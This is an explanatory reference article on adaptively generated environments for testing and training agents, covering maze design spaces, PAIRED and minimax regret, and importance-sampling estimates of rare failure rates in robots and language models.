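# Adaptively generated environments as stress tests of agent robustness

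## What does it mean to search for environments in which an agent fails?

Adaptive environment generation is a way of testing or training an artificial agent. A program builds an environment for the agent to act in, records how well the agent does, and uses that record to decide what to build next. When used as a test, the method is meant to find situations in which the agent fails before they come up in real use. It developed in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and researchers now also apply it to agents that run on large language models.

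### A maze with free parameters

Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, defines an agent as a system that acts in response to the current state of its environment to accomplish some task. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained such agents to find a goal in a maze. The maze is a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a border of walls, which leaves 13 by 13, or 169, tiles inside. The agent starts on one of these tiles, the goal occupies another, and up to 50 more hold walls. The agent sees only a patch of five by five tiles at a time and knows which way it is facing.

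The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, usually by giving each possible action a probability. One run through the maze is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in that episode, with later rewards normally counting slightly less. In this maze, the only reward comes at the goal. An agent that reaches the goal at step *M* out of an allowed *T* receives 1 − 0.9 × *M*/*T*, so reaching it at step 50 of 250 earns 0.82. An agent that never reaches it earns nothing.

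The environment is everything the agent acts in and on. In a maze, that includes the tiles and walls, and also how the maze works, such as the rule that a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The maze is only a template until the positions of the start, the goal and the walls are set. These positions are its free parameters, and setting all of them produces a level, a term Jiang takes from research on games.

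In formal terms a level is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is partially observable because the agent sees only part of the state, and Markov because the next state depends on the present state and action alone, whatever happened before. The template is an *underspecified* POMDP, which Dennis and colleagues write as a list of eight items:

*M* = ⟨*A*, *O*, Θ, *S*, *T*, *I*, *R*, γ⟩

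*A* is the set of actions the agent can take, and *O* is the set of its possible observations. *S* is the set of states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment. The transition function *T* (not the step limit above) gives the probability of each next state, given the current state, the action and the free parameters. *I* maps each state to the agent's observation of it, and *R* maps each state to a reward. The discount factor γ sets how quickly rewards lose weight over time. The return is the sum of γ*ᵗ* × *rₜ* over the steps *t* of the episode, where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t*.

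The last item, Θ, is the set of values that the free parameters can take, and it is the only one that an ordinary POMDP lacks. Choosing one setting θ from Θ turns the template *M* into a particular level, *M*_θ. In the maze, θ lists which tiles are the start, the goal and the walls. The definition also lets θ change at every time step, which the maze does not need. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot on which a new outside force acts at each time step, so that one level is a sequence of forces. Jiang points out that the standard version leaves θ out of the agent's observations, because its purpose was to study how agents cope with settings they do not know.

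### Why no list can cover the maze

How many levels does this modest template allow? The start can go on any of 169 tiles and the goal on any of the remaining 168. The walls can then take up any set of at most 50 tiles out of the last 167. Multiplying these out gives

169 × 168 × Σ C(167, *k*), with *k* running from 0 to 50, ≈ 6 × 10⁴⁷,

where C(167, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* tiles from 167. The figure includes mazes in which no path leads to the goal, and it counts rotations and mirror images separately, but dividing by eight to remove those hardly dents it. A computer that had run a billion mazes a second since the Big Bang would by now have covered less than one in 10²¹ of them. So every test of a maze agent is a test on a vanishingly small selection, and what matters is how the tester selects.

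Robustness is usually tested on a fixed suite of levels, which people write in advance and which stays the same for every agent. Dennis and colleagues used one to measure their own results. It included a layout of four connected rooms, a layout of sixteen, a labyrinth and a maze, and a person had designed the last three to be hard. Because every agent takes the same test, people can compare different agents, even those built a year apart.

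They also contain only what their designers thought of. Dennis and colleagues write that listing every edge case relevant to a real application could be impractical or impossible. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows how quickly imagination becomes the bottleneck. It describes a benchmark of 135 small games whose rules and aims the player has to work out unaided. The foundation set up its own game studio to make them, and coming up with ideas for new games was often harder than programming them.

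The other weakness is that scores on a fixed suite can climb very fast. In March 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 under test conditions common to all providers was 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model.

It is hard to tell from the score alone whether a rise of this kind reflects broader ability or practice on similar material. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how such practice could work for the two earlier benchmarks in the series, which consist of puzzles on coloured grids. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same type, has the model solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats the process, over millions of puzzles if necessary. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, by design or by accident. Its evidence is that Google's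 Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the puzzles were in the training data, but it doesn't establish how much of the score they account for.

Random sampling draws the environment parameters θ at random, regardless of how the agent has done so far, so the environments are not limited to what a designer can imagine. When used in training, this is called domain randomisation. It produces mazes that nobody would have drawn by hand, but nearly all of them consist of scattered, isolated blocks that an agent can easily walk around. In *PAIRED*, a short account for general readers, Jaques and Dennis (2021) show an agent that had trained on many such mazes but could not find the goal in a plain four-room layout, because it had never learned to walk around a wall. The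 random generator could have produced the four-room layout, but was very unlikely to.

A rough calculation shows how unlikely a random maze is to contain rooms. Suppose the rooms come from a cross of walls through the middle of the grid, with exactly one door in each of its four arms, and stray blocks elsewhere don't matter. If 50 walls fall at random on the 169 tiles, such a cross appears about once in nine billion mazes. A tester who sees no failure in a million random mazes therefore still knows almost nothing about how the agent handles rooms, despite having learned a good deal about how it handles scattered blocks.

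### The parts of an adaptive search

The remaining option is adaptive search, in which the tester, in practice a program, chooses new levels based on how the agent did on earlier ones. Suppose the agent barely reached the goal in one maze. The program moves a single wall, runs the agent again, and keeps the altered maze if the agent does worse. After hundreds of these steps, it may find a maze in which the agent fails completely and which random sampling would almost never have produced.

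Every search of this type needs a design space, which is the set of all levels its generator can produce. For the maze, this is the set of 6 × 10⁴⁷ just counted, which depends on the generator's rules as well as the grid. Dennis and colleagues also tried a generator that went through the 169 tiles one by one and put a start, a goal, a wall or nothing on each, without the 50-wall limit. Agents trained in this larger space did much worse. They ended up solving mazes with paths about 2 steps long on average, compared with about 15 with the limited generator. The researchers guess that an untrained generator in the larger space mostly built unsolvable mazes, which gave neither it nor the agents anything to learn from.

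The program then needs a score, a number that measures how promising a level is. The obvious score, the agent's own return with the lowest ranked first, also puts impossible levels at the top. Every agent gets zero in a maze with a walled-in goal, so failing there is no evidence of a weakness. Much of the research in this field is about finding a better score.

The program also needs a way to get from the levels it has already tried to the next ones. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced, trains a second learning program to place the walls, while POET and ACCEL make small changes to levels kept from earlier rounds. All such methods assume that results on tried levels give some information about untried ones. In the example above, moving one wall was worth doing only because mazes that differ by one wall tend to be similarly hard for the agent. If an agent's failures were scattered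 over the design space without any pattern, no adaptive search could do better than random draws.

When a search finds no failures, the agent may be robust, or any one of the three parts may have failed. The generator may have been unable to build levels on which the agent would fail, the score may have ranked those levels too low, or the program may never have reached them.

### Training an agent, or testing a frozen one

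Researchers put the same machinery to two uses, and results from one do not automatically carry over to the other.

The older literature mostly uses this kind of search for training. The procedure in Dennis and colleagues starts with an agent that acts at random, generates levels suited to the agent's current state, trains it on them, and repeats until the policy stops changing or the computing budget runs out. They call the choice of levels in this loop unsupervised environment design (UED). Because the agent keeps changing, a level that defeated it earlier may now be too easy, so the program has to keep finding new ones. The end product is the trained policy, and most of the levels can be discarded.

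The agent receives no further training during testing, so the search can run for a long time and build on all its earlier results. It produces a collection of levels on which this particular agent fails. Dennis and colleagues also hoped for this use. They write that many risks come from a system acting unexpectedly in a situation its designer had not considered, and that automatic generation might detect some of the troublesome cases before deployment.

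The best level for training an agent need not be the best for testing it. A maze that the agent solves about half the time is good for training, because the agent can learn from the difference between its successes and failures. A tester would prefer a maze that is clearly solvable but that the agent fails every time.

Both uses share a bias, however, because the search picks levels based on how the agent did on them, so they are not a fair sample of what the agent will meet later. In training, according to Jiang, an agent in an environment with an element of chance can learn the odds of the selected levels instead of the real ones, and choose badly as a result. In testing, failures found by search prove that the agent can fail in those ways, but they give no estimate of how often it will.

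### Three grades of unanticipated obstacle

The approach is attractive because it might find obstacles that nobody anticipated. "Unanticipated" can mean quite different things, so this reference divides such obstacles into grades, which are its own and not standard in the field.

The mildest grade is a *rare setting*. The designers allowed for obstacles of this kind, and their generator can produce the setting, but so seldom that no one has tried it. The standard example is the four-room layout, which has a normal number of walls and is easy to solve. Dennis and colleagues included it in their tests because random sampling was unlikely to generate it.

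In an *unforeseen combination*, the designers knew about each ingredient but not what the ingredients do together. For example, they may have known that the agent sees only five tiles by five and that mazes contain long corridors, but not realised that two distant junctions can look exactly the same through so small a window. Even in a maze where no single wall is unusual, an agent that correctly turns left at the first junction may then turn left at the second and walk in a circle until its time is up.

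In the strongest grade, the obstacle is of *a kind outside the design space*. The maze generator places only a start, a goal and walls, so it can never produce a guard who patrols the corridors or a door that opens only for an agent carrying a key. Such obstacles can be ordinary. ARC Prize mentions a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols among those it uses to test language models.

The line between the two milder grades is blurry, because both kinds of level are points in Θ and differ in how much the designers had understood. People will sometimes disagree about that, especially once they have seen the failure. The third grade is easier to separate from the others, because either some θ in Θ produces the obstacle or none does. If none does, a better score or a cleverer way of moving through Θ will not help. Unless a program can be made to extend the template on its own, someone has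 to think of guards, add them to the states, and add a rule for their movement to the transition function.

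## How many random tests does a rare failure take, and how many does a search save?

Random testing finds rare failures slowly. Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of episodes when levels are sampled at random, in proportion to how often they occur in use. A tester who runs *n* independent episodes sees no failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) for small *p*. The chance of seeing no failure is therefore about 37% after 1/*p* episodes, 14% after 2/*p*, and 5% after 3/*p*.

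Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, applied this reasoning to a simulated humanoid that has to stay on its feet from a given starting pose. It fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. They trained five such agents, and the median one fell once in about 110,000 episodes. For a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, a tester needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/110,000) ≈ 330,000 episodes.

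Training the agent took about 275,000 episodes. A tester who ran that many random tests would still have a one-in-twelve chance of seeing no fall and concluding that the agent was safe.

Measuring the failure rate takes far more episodes than seeing one failure. The relative error of an estimate from random episodes is about 1/√(*np*), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 11 million episodes for this humanoid. Uesato and colleagues imagine a carmaker for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. That carmaker would have to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per mile, which by the calculation above takes about 300 million miles of test driving without an accident.

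### A predictor trained on weaker agents

Running a car with a safety driver costs much more than running a small neural network. Uesato and colleagues therefore used a network to screen levels, and ran the agent only on those it rated most likely to cause a failure. In their driving task, a level is a race track described by 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall is a failure. In the humanoid task, a level is a starting pose. The agent and the simulator are both partly random, so the same level can end in failure on one run and not on the next. Each level θ therefore has its own failure probability *f*(θ). If testers knew *f*, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly on the level where *f* is highest.

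The researchers don't know how likely the agent is to fail on a given level, and can hardly learn it from the finished agent. In 200,000 episodes the median humanoid would fall about twice, far too few examples to train a network on. But the agent had fallen much more often earlier in training, and the training program had recorded where. The researchers therefore used the last 200,000 training episodes (150,000 for driving), leaving out the beginning, when the agent failed too often to be informative. On these they trained a predictor that takes in the level, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and returns a probability of failure.

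To find failures, their program draws 10,000 random poses from the usual generator, rates each one with the predictor, and runs the agent only on the pose with the worst rating. If the agent stays up, the program draws another 10,000, which gives the search some variety. For driving, it draws 1,000 tracks at a time. The researchers didn't search directly for the predictor's maximum because it might be hard to find and might be a mistake.

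A toy model shows why weaker agents can help. Suppose the failure probability is a product, *g*(θ) × *h*(*a*), where *g* is the danger of the level and *h* the fragility of agent *a*. An early agent whose *h* is a thousand times the finished agent's supplies examples of failure a thousand times faster, and they all carry information about *g*. Even a large error in the predictor's estimate of *h* for the finished agent doesn't change how it ranks the levels, because *h* is the same for every level.

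In the driving task, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 1,000 with random testing to 5 with the search. In the humanoid task it fell from 110,000 to 33, and to 11 when the researchers made the batches ten times larger. They also tried rerunning the agent on its old training failures, most recent first. This took a median of 10,000 episodes for the humanoid, but for one of the five agents none of the old failures recurred. Impossible starting poses are unlikely to explain the humanoid's falls, since every pose came from an episode in which another trained agent had stayed upright.

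The figure of 33 excludes the 70 minutes spent training the predictor. With that time included, the search cut the expected time to find a fall from 77 hours to about 76 minutes, a 61-fold reduction. For driving, the reduction was 27-fold. Neither figure counts the work of producing the training log, which the developer already has. An outside tester who has only the finished agent would first have to obtain or train weaker versions of it.

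### From failures found to a failure rate

Importance sampling, a long-established statistical technique, can recover an agent's ordinary failure rate from a biased selection of tests. Let *P*(θ) be the probability with which level θ occurs in use, and *Q*(θ) the probability with which the tester picks it. After *n* tests the estimate is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) × Σ *Wₜ* × *Cₜ*, where *Wₜ* = *P*(θₜ)/*Q*(θₜ),

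and *Cₜ* is 1 if test *t* ended in failure and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose one track in 1,000 has a hairpin bend, and a driving agent crashes on half of the hairpin tracks and nowhere else. Its true failure rate is 0.0005. A tester who puts hairpins on half of the test tracks will see about 25 crashes in 100 tests. Hairpins are 500 times as common in these tests as in real use, so each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. With 25 crashes, the weighted total is 0.05, and dividing it by 100 tests gives the true rate of 0.0005. It would take 2,000 random tests on average to produce one crash.

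The same cancellation works for any *Q*. The expected value of one term in the sum is

Σ *Q*(θ) × [*P*(θ)/*Q*(θ)] × *f*(θ) = Σ *P*(θ) × *f*(θ) = *p*,

with the sums running over all levels. A poor predictor therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided that *Q* is above zero wherever a failure can occur in use.

Uesato and colleagues show that the noise is smallest when *Q* is proportional to *P*(θ) × √*f*(θ). If the tester used *f* itself instead of its square root, levels on which the agent fails only occasionally would come up too rarely, and each failure on them would carry a very large weight. Their program draws levels from *P*, keeps each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, and runs the agent on those it keeps.

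They then measured how many episodes it took to land within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. For driving, their method took 750 episodes and random testing took 11,000. For the humanoid, the numbers were 15,000 and 510,000. They calculated the true rates from 5 million random episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid. The savings, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimator has to sample all the ways the agent fails, while a search can stop at the first failure.

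This kind of estimate also helps developers choose between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved during training. By the end of random testing, 36 had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the weighted estimates was more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing. Robustness had not risen steadily over training, so picking the last version would not have been safe either.

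An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many testers, but it can still be far off for almost every one of them. Suppose the agent in the example also crashes on half of the tracks with a chicane, a tight double bend that occurs on one track in 1,000. Its true crash rate is then 0.001. If the predictor rates chicanes as harmless, the tester may draw one only once in 100,000 tests and give it a weight of 100. Out of a hundred testers who each run 1,000 tests, about 99 never draw a chicane and report about half the true rate. A tester who does see a chicane crash reports a rate above 0.1.

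A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the tests, say a tenth, directly from *P*. No weight can then exceed ten. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound the failure probability over a set of starting states. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided tests side by side, which at worst doubles the number of tests.

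### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

The predictor is useful only if the finished agent has trouble in roughly the same places as its earlier versions, a limitation Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, add that agents act partly at random during training to explore, so some logged failures are accidents that reveal little about the level.

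In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the assumption directly. They took training logs from three simulated tasks (parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright and driving from camera images) and reran the finished agent on most of the logged levels. Their counts imply that it passed about 60% of the levels logged as failures in parking and for the humanoid, and nearly 40% in driving. Of the levels the finished agent failed, the log had recorded a pass on about 30% in parking, 45% in driving and 57% for the humanoid. Exploration noise probably accounts for some of these changes. Even so, a failure logged during training on a particular level is weak evidence that the finished agent will fail there.

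A predictor can tolerate some of this because it learns about regions of the design space as well as single levels. An agent may have learned to park from a position where it once failed, but still fail when the car starts facing the other way. In the parking task, Xu and colleagues ranked 3,000 random levels with a simple predictor, much as Uesato and colleagues had done, and ran the agent on the top 50. This found 2.0 new failures on average, compared with 0.5 from 50 random tests. That fourfold gain is far below a thousandfold, partly because failures were more common here to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The finished parking agent failed on 1.4% of the logged levels.

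Later programs find more failures using the same logs. Where Uesato and colleagues only picked from randomly generated levels, Biagiola and Tonella's program uses the predictor to alter promising levels step by step. It found 50% more failures across the same kinds of task, and the failures were more varied. Xu and colleagues replaced the predictor with one that predicts the whole episode, including the agent's likely actions, and estimates whether it would end in failure. With 50 tests, it found 14.5 new failures in parking, against 11.2 for the best earlier predictor, and 12.2 against 6.8 in driving. The difference in the humanoid task, 21.5 against 17.6, could be due to chance.

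### Rarer failures and other sources of chance

So far, the tester has chosen only how an episode starts. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lets the tester choose a disturbance at every time step, such as a small push on a balancing pendulum. An episode's weight is then the product of the ratios at each step, which can quickly become very large. For example, a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000. The method limits this growth by learning which disturbances to apply in which state. It needs a score for how close each episode came to failure, so a record of passes and failures is not enough. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) handles large numbers of parameters by giving *Q* a simpler mathematical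 structure.

Robotics researchers have also used the technique outside simulation. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used a learned risk score to choose terrain for a simulated four-legged robot and object positions for a real robot arm. They estimated the four-legged robot's failure rate at 3.58 × 10⁻⁴. At that rate, random testing would have produced about 43 failures in the roughly 120,000 episodes they ran, while their counts imply at least 681. In 50 trials of the arm putting a banana on a plate, they estimated a failure rate of 11%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%. The weights in those trials were so uneven that the effective sample size, a standard measure of how much information weighted data carry, was only about 12, so the weighting did not remove the need for more trials.

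Test episodes are cheaper to run with language models. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, turned school maths problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, with about 100,000 versions of each. Their program starts with every slot value equally likely, runs the model, makes the values that appear in failed problems more likely, and repeats. It then estimates the failure rate with importance weights. This reduced the number of tests needed, compared with random sampling, by a factor ranging from about 4 to 156. The program could learn from the tested models' own failures, without using weaker models, because they got between roughly one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 problems wrong. Uesato and colleagues had rejected this approach for their humanoid because it failed too rarely. Kim and colleagues had to leave out the pairs of model and template with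 too few failures, so the 99.999% reliability in their title is still mostly a target.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, reached much rarer events by searching over model parameters instead of environments. They keep the prompt fixed and study rare outputs that result from the model's random choice of words. Their program changes the parameters of a copy of the model until the copy produces the event often, then weights each output by how much less likely the original was to produce it. They tested it on events with known probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, such as the appearance of particular words. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the training of the copy. The estimates are rough, and on the smaller of the two models the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor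 of about 16. The larger model has only 2.6 billion parameters. The method doesn't need weaker agents or examples of failure, but it cannot reveal obstacles in the environment because it never changes the environment.

### The distribution has to be known

All these estimates depend on the distribution *P*. Delecki and colleagues note that engineers usually build such distributions from real-world data or expert judgement. If the tester assumed that hairpins occur on one road in 1,000 but they really occur on one in 100, the agent in the example crashes ten times as often as the tester reported, even though every calculation was correct. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the tracks came from a random generator and the poses from another agent's movements, so the rate of one fall in 110,000 applies only to those poses. A tester who later gets better information about *P* can recalculate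 the weights without running new episodes, as long as the original tests covered the levels that turn out to be common.

The dependence on *P* also limits what a search of this type can find. Uesato and colleagues deliberately exclude inputs from outside the agent's training distribution, and the levels they test come from the same generator that random testing uses. A random tester with enough time would have found the same failures. These failures occur in rare settings, which are the mildest grade of unanticipated obstacle. Kim and colleagues found a clear example. On one template, about 82% of the errors made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from problems in which the fraction 2/7 filled a particular slot. The template allowed 2/7 from the start, and the search identified it as the troublesome value.

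A search that runs only the level rated riskiest out of 10,000 is less likely than random testing to try unforeseen combinations. The predictor gives high risk ratings to levels that resemble logged failures, so a combination that never came up in training, or never caused trouble then, is likely to get a low rating. The humanoid predictor partly compensates by rating poses as riskier the further they are from anything in the log.

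Uesato and colleagues ran their driving tests with no other cars on the track, so traffic is outside the design space and has probability zero under *P*. A driving agent that crashed into every car it met could still have a very low estimated failure rate.

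## What should the search look for, if not simply the lowest score?

Searching for the lowest score works well if every level can be solved. Uesato and colleagues could simply look for falls because another agent had stayed upright in every pose they used. A generator that can put walls anywhere may create levels that no agent can solve.

A *minimax adversary* is a program that learns to build the levels on which an agent scores lowest. Dennis and colleagues trained one to build mazes, rewarding it with the negative of the agent's average return. It tended to build mazes with unreachable goals. Agents trained on its mazes learned to solve paths only about as long as those solved by agents trained on random mazes. Using several adversaries and agents, and pairing them afresh for each episode, made no real difference.

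The adversary drifts towards impossible levels because training makes solvable ones less rewarding to build. When an agent practises on a hard but solvable maze, its return there rises, so the adversary gets less reward for building that maze again. In a maze without a path, the agent's return stays at zero however long it trains. A frozen agent doesn't improve, but a search for its lowest score also leads to impossible mazes, because no maze can score below zero.

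Limiting the adversary can prevent this, but someone has to find the right limit. Dennis and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot while an adversary twisted its joints at every time step. They capped the adversary's force at a tenth of the robot's strength and raised the cap to full strength over 300 rounds of training. The minimax adversary then held the robot's reward near zero for the rest of training.

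### Regret, and how PAIRED estimates it

Dennis and colleagues proposed to score levels by regret instead. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the best return achievable there minus the return that π gets:

Regret(π, θ) = max *U*(π′, θ) − *U*(π, θ)

Here *U*(π, θ) is the average return of π on θ, and the maximum runs over all possible policies π′. Regret is zero in a maze with a walled-in goal, since even the best policy gets nothing there, and in a maze that the agent already solves by the shortest route. Regret is high only where the agent does badly and another policy would do well.

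In most environments nobody knows the best achievable return. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates it with a second agent. It trains three neural networks together: an adversary that builds the levels, the agent under test (the "protagonist") and a reference agent (the "antagonist").

Each round of training begins with the adversary building a maze, one object at a time. It sees the whole grid, and it also receives a set of random numbers so that it can build a different maze each time. Both agents then play several episodes in the finished maze, and the program calculates

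estimated regret = best return of the reference agent − mean return of the agent under test.

The adversary receives this number as its reward. The reference agent also earns more when the number is high, and the agent under test earns more when it is low. All three networks then update, and the next round begins.

In a maze, where the same steps always lead to the same place, it makes sense to use the reference agent's best return to estimate regret. If the agent has reached the goal in 30 steps even once, some policy can do so every time, so its best return is never higher than the true maximum. In a partly random environment, a lucky episode can push the estimate above the true regret.

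Dennis and colleagues also tried giving the two agents the ordinary maze reward and using regret only for the adversary, and the agents learned to solve longer mazes. They suspect regret is a noisy reward for an agent because it depends on another agent's performance, which the first agent can neither see nor control.

Regret also favours easy levels over hard ones, as long as the agent fails on both. Suppose the agent fails to reach the goal within the 250-step limit in two mazes, one with a shortest path of 10 steps and the other with a shortest path of 100. The reward for reaching the goal shrinks with every step, so the regret is 0.96 in the short maze and 0.64 in the long one, and the adversary gets a higher reward for building the short one. Once the agent can solve that maze, the adversary has to build something harder to get any reward. Jaques and Dennis describe the result as a curriculum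 that starts with easy mazes and becomes steadily harder. This order is also useful for testing, because failures on simple levels are easier to diagnose.

### Four mazes and three scores

The choice of score changes what a search finds. Suppose, for example, that the agent under test occasionally reaches the goal by chance in mazes B and D, while the reference agent never reaches it in D.

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent under test (mean) | Reference agent (best) | True regret | Estimated regret |
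|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: four rooms | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| C: open grid | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| D: long winding corridor | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.78 | −0.02 |

A search for the lowest return picks maze A, which nobody can solve. Random sampling picks each maze equally often. A search for the highest regret, whether true or estimated, picks maze B, where the agent's failure is real and probably fixable.

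Once the tester has recorded B, true regret ranks D next, at 0.78, but estimated regret ranks C next, at 0.01. A tester using the estimate may therefore conclude that the agent has no serious weaknesses left. The best-performing versions of PAIRED replaced negative estimates with zero, which gives D the same score as the impossible maze A. Such an estimate cannot distinguish a level with no solution from one the reference agent has not learned to solve.

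This blind spot matters most for weaknesses that the two agents share. In PAIRED, both agents have the same network design, learning method and narrow view, so the reference agent may confuse the same look-alike junctions and walk in the same circle as the agent under test.

Dennis and colleagues worried that the reference agent might stop improving and so limit how complex the mazes could become. They tried using whichever agent in a group was currently best as the reference, and subtracting the group's average return. This did worse than using a permanent reference agent, though still better than random mazes or a minimax adversary. This may be because only a permanent reference agent can specialise in the adversary's mazes.

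Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested how a poor estimate of regret affects training. In one of their tasks, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests count. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is useful. A few have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned to collect keys for their own sake wastes time there. They compared exact regret, which they calculated with a path-finding program, with an estimate based on the best return seen so far on each level. With exact regret, their most flexible search produced agents that did well on the rare levels even when these made up only one in 100,000 levels from the random generator. With the estimate, the same search did worse than random sampling. Agents seldom get high returns by luck on levels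 with few chests, so the estimate rated those levels too low.

A search can also go wrong when the reference agent is too good. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, ran PAIRED on a car-racing task and found that the adversary settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the reference agent. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, traced the problem to the agent under test, which fell behind early and never recovered. After 5 million steps, it still could not follow circular tracks that the reference agent drove easily, although both had the same learning method and data. PAIRED had failed as a training method but was still useful as a test, since a tester would want to know that a car cannot follow a plain circle.

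### From scoring levels to choosing policies

Regret can also serve as a rule for choosing between policies. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest. The rule belongs to the theory of decisions under ignorance, in which someone knows what situations are possible but not how likely each is. Dennis and colleagues match each way of selecting levels to a rule from this theory:

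- Random sampling follows the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace. It treats all levels as equally likely and prefers the policy with the best average return.
- A minimax adversary follows Abraham Wald's maximin principle, which prefers the policy with the best worst-case return.
- PAIRED approximates minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951.

Two of their examples show how the first two rules can go wrong. In both, a return of 75 or more counts as success. In the first example, a cautious policy earns 0 on each of two levels, while a bolder one earns 100 on one level and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the cautious policy because its worst return is higher, although only the bolder one ever succeeds. In the second example, a reliable policy earns 75 on each of five levels. Five rival policies each earn 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four.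 Every rival averages 80, so the principle of insufficient reason selects a policy that fails one level in five. Minimax regret selects the reliable policy, because its largest regret is 25 and each rival's is 100.

If a tester knows how often each level occurs, the natural choice is an average weighted by those frequencies, as in importance sampling. Minimax regret is useful when nobody knows the frequencies, or when a rare level may become common later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested such a case. A mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze, so it can do well by learning to go to the corner and ignore the cheese. With random sampling, mice learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels, while with regret-based selection 1% was enough. The researchers also prove that a policy close to minimax regret stays close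 to optimal under any later mix of levels, provided the levels lie within the design space and the agent can see which level it is in.

### Two theorems and their conditions

The appeal of minimax regret rests on two theorems by Dennis and colleagues. The first concerns the rule itself and has three conditions:

- Every return counts clearly as either a success or a failure.
- The returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.
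- At least one policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

If all three hold, any policy chosen by minimax regret also succeeds on every level where success is possible.

A policy that succeeds on every solvable level may still lose some return by being slow, but always less than the gap. Failing on even one solvable level loses at least the gap, so a policy that fails this way has a higher maximum regret and is not chosen under minimax regret.

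The maze reward breaks the second condition. A success earns between 0.1, at the last permitted step, and nearly 1, so the spread among successes is about 0.9, while the gap between the slowest success and a failure is only 0.1. A minimax-regret policy may still solve every solvable maze, but this theorem doesn't prove it. A flat reward of 1 for reaching the goal would meet the condition, but regret would then no longer favour the easiest failure. A smaller bonus for speed, with successes worth between 0.6 and 1, would meet the condition and still favour the easiest failure.

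The second theorem connects PAIRED to the rule by showing that the agent under test has a minimax-regret policy if two conditions hold. The three networks must have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and the adversary and the reference agent must also be unable to gain by changing together. The proof treats the adversary and the reference agent as one player, whose gain is always the tested agent's loss, and applies a standard result about such games.

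A simple case shows why the condition about changing together matters. Suppose the adversary builds only mazes with walled-in goals, and both agents have learned to stand still. Neither agent can gain by moving, because no path exists. The adversary cannot gain by building a solvable maze, because both agents would stand still there too. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the agent under test has not learned to solve any maze. The adversary and the reference agent could escape it only by changing together, with one building a solvable maze and the other learning to solve it. Without this condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the agent under test does at least as well as the reference agent on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the reference agent is poor.

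*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) combines the two results in their usual form: at equilibrium, and with suitable rewards, the agent can solve every solvable level. But Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED probably won't reach an equilibrium, because it trains neural networks against one another and no known theory guarantees that such training converges. They add that the game theory result used in the proof does not apply to networks trained this way.

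Their own method replaces the level-building network with a list of levels and adjusts how often the agent trains on each. They prove that it converges, though only to a point where small changes no longer help either side. It did better than earlier methods in two of three environments, but in those experiments they dropped some of the proof's assumptions because keeping them made the results worse.

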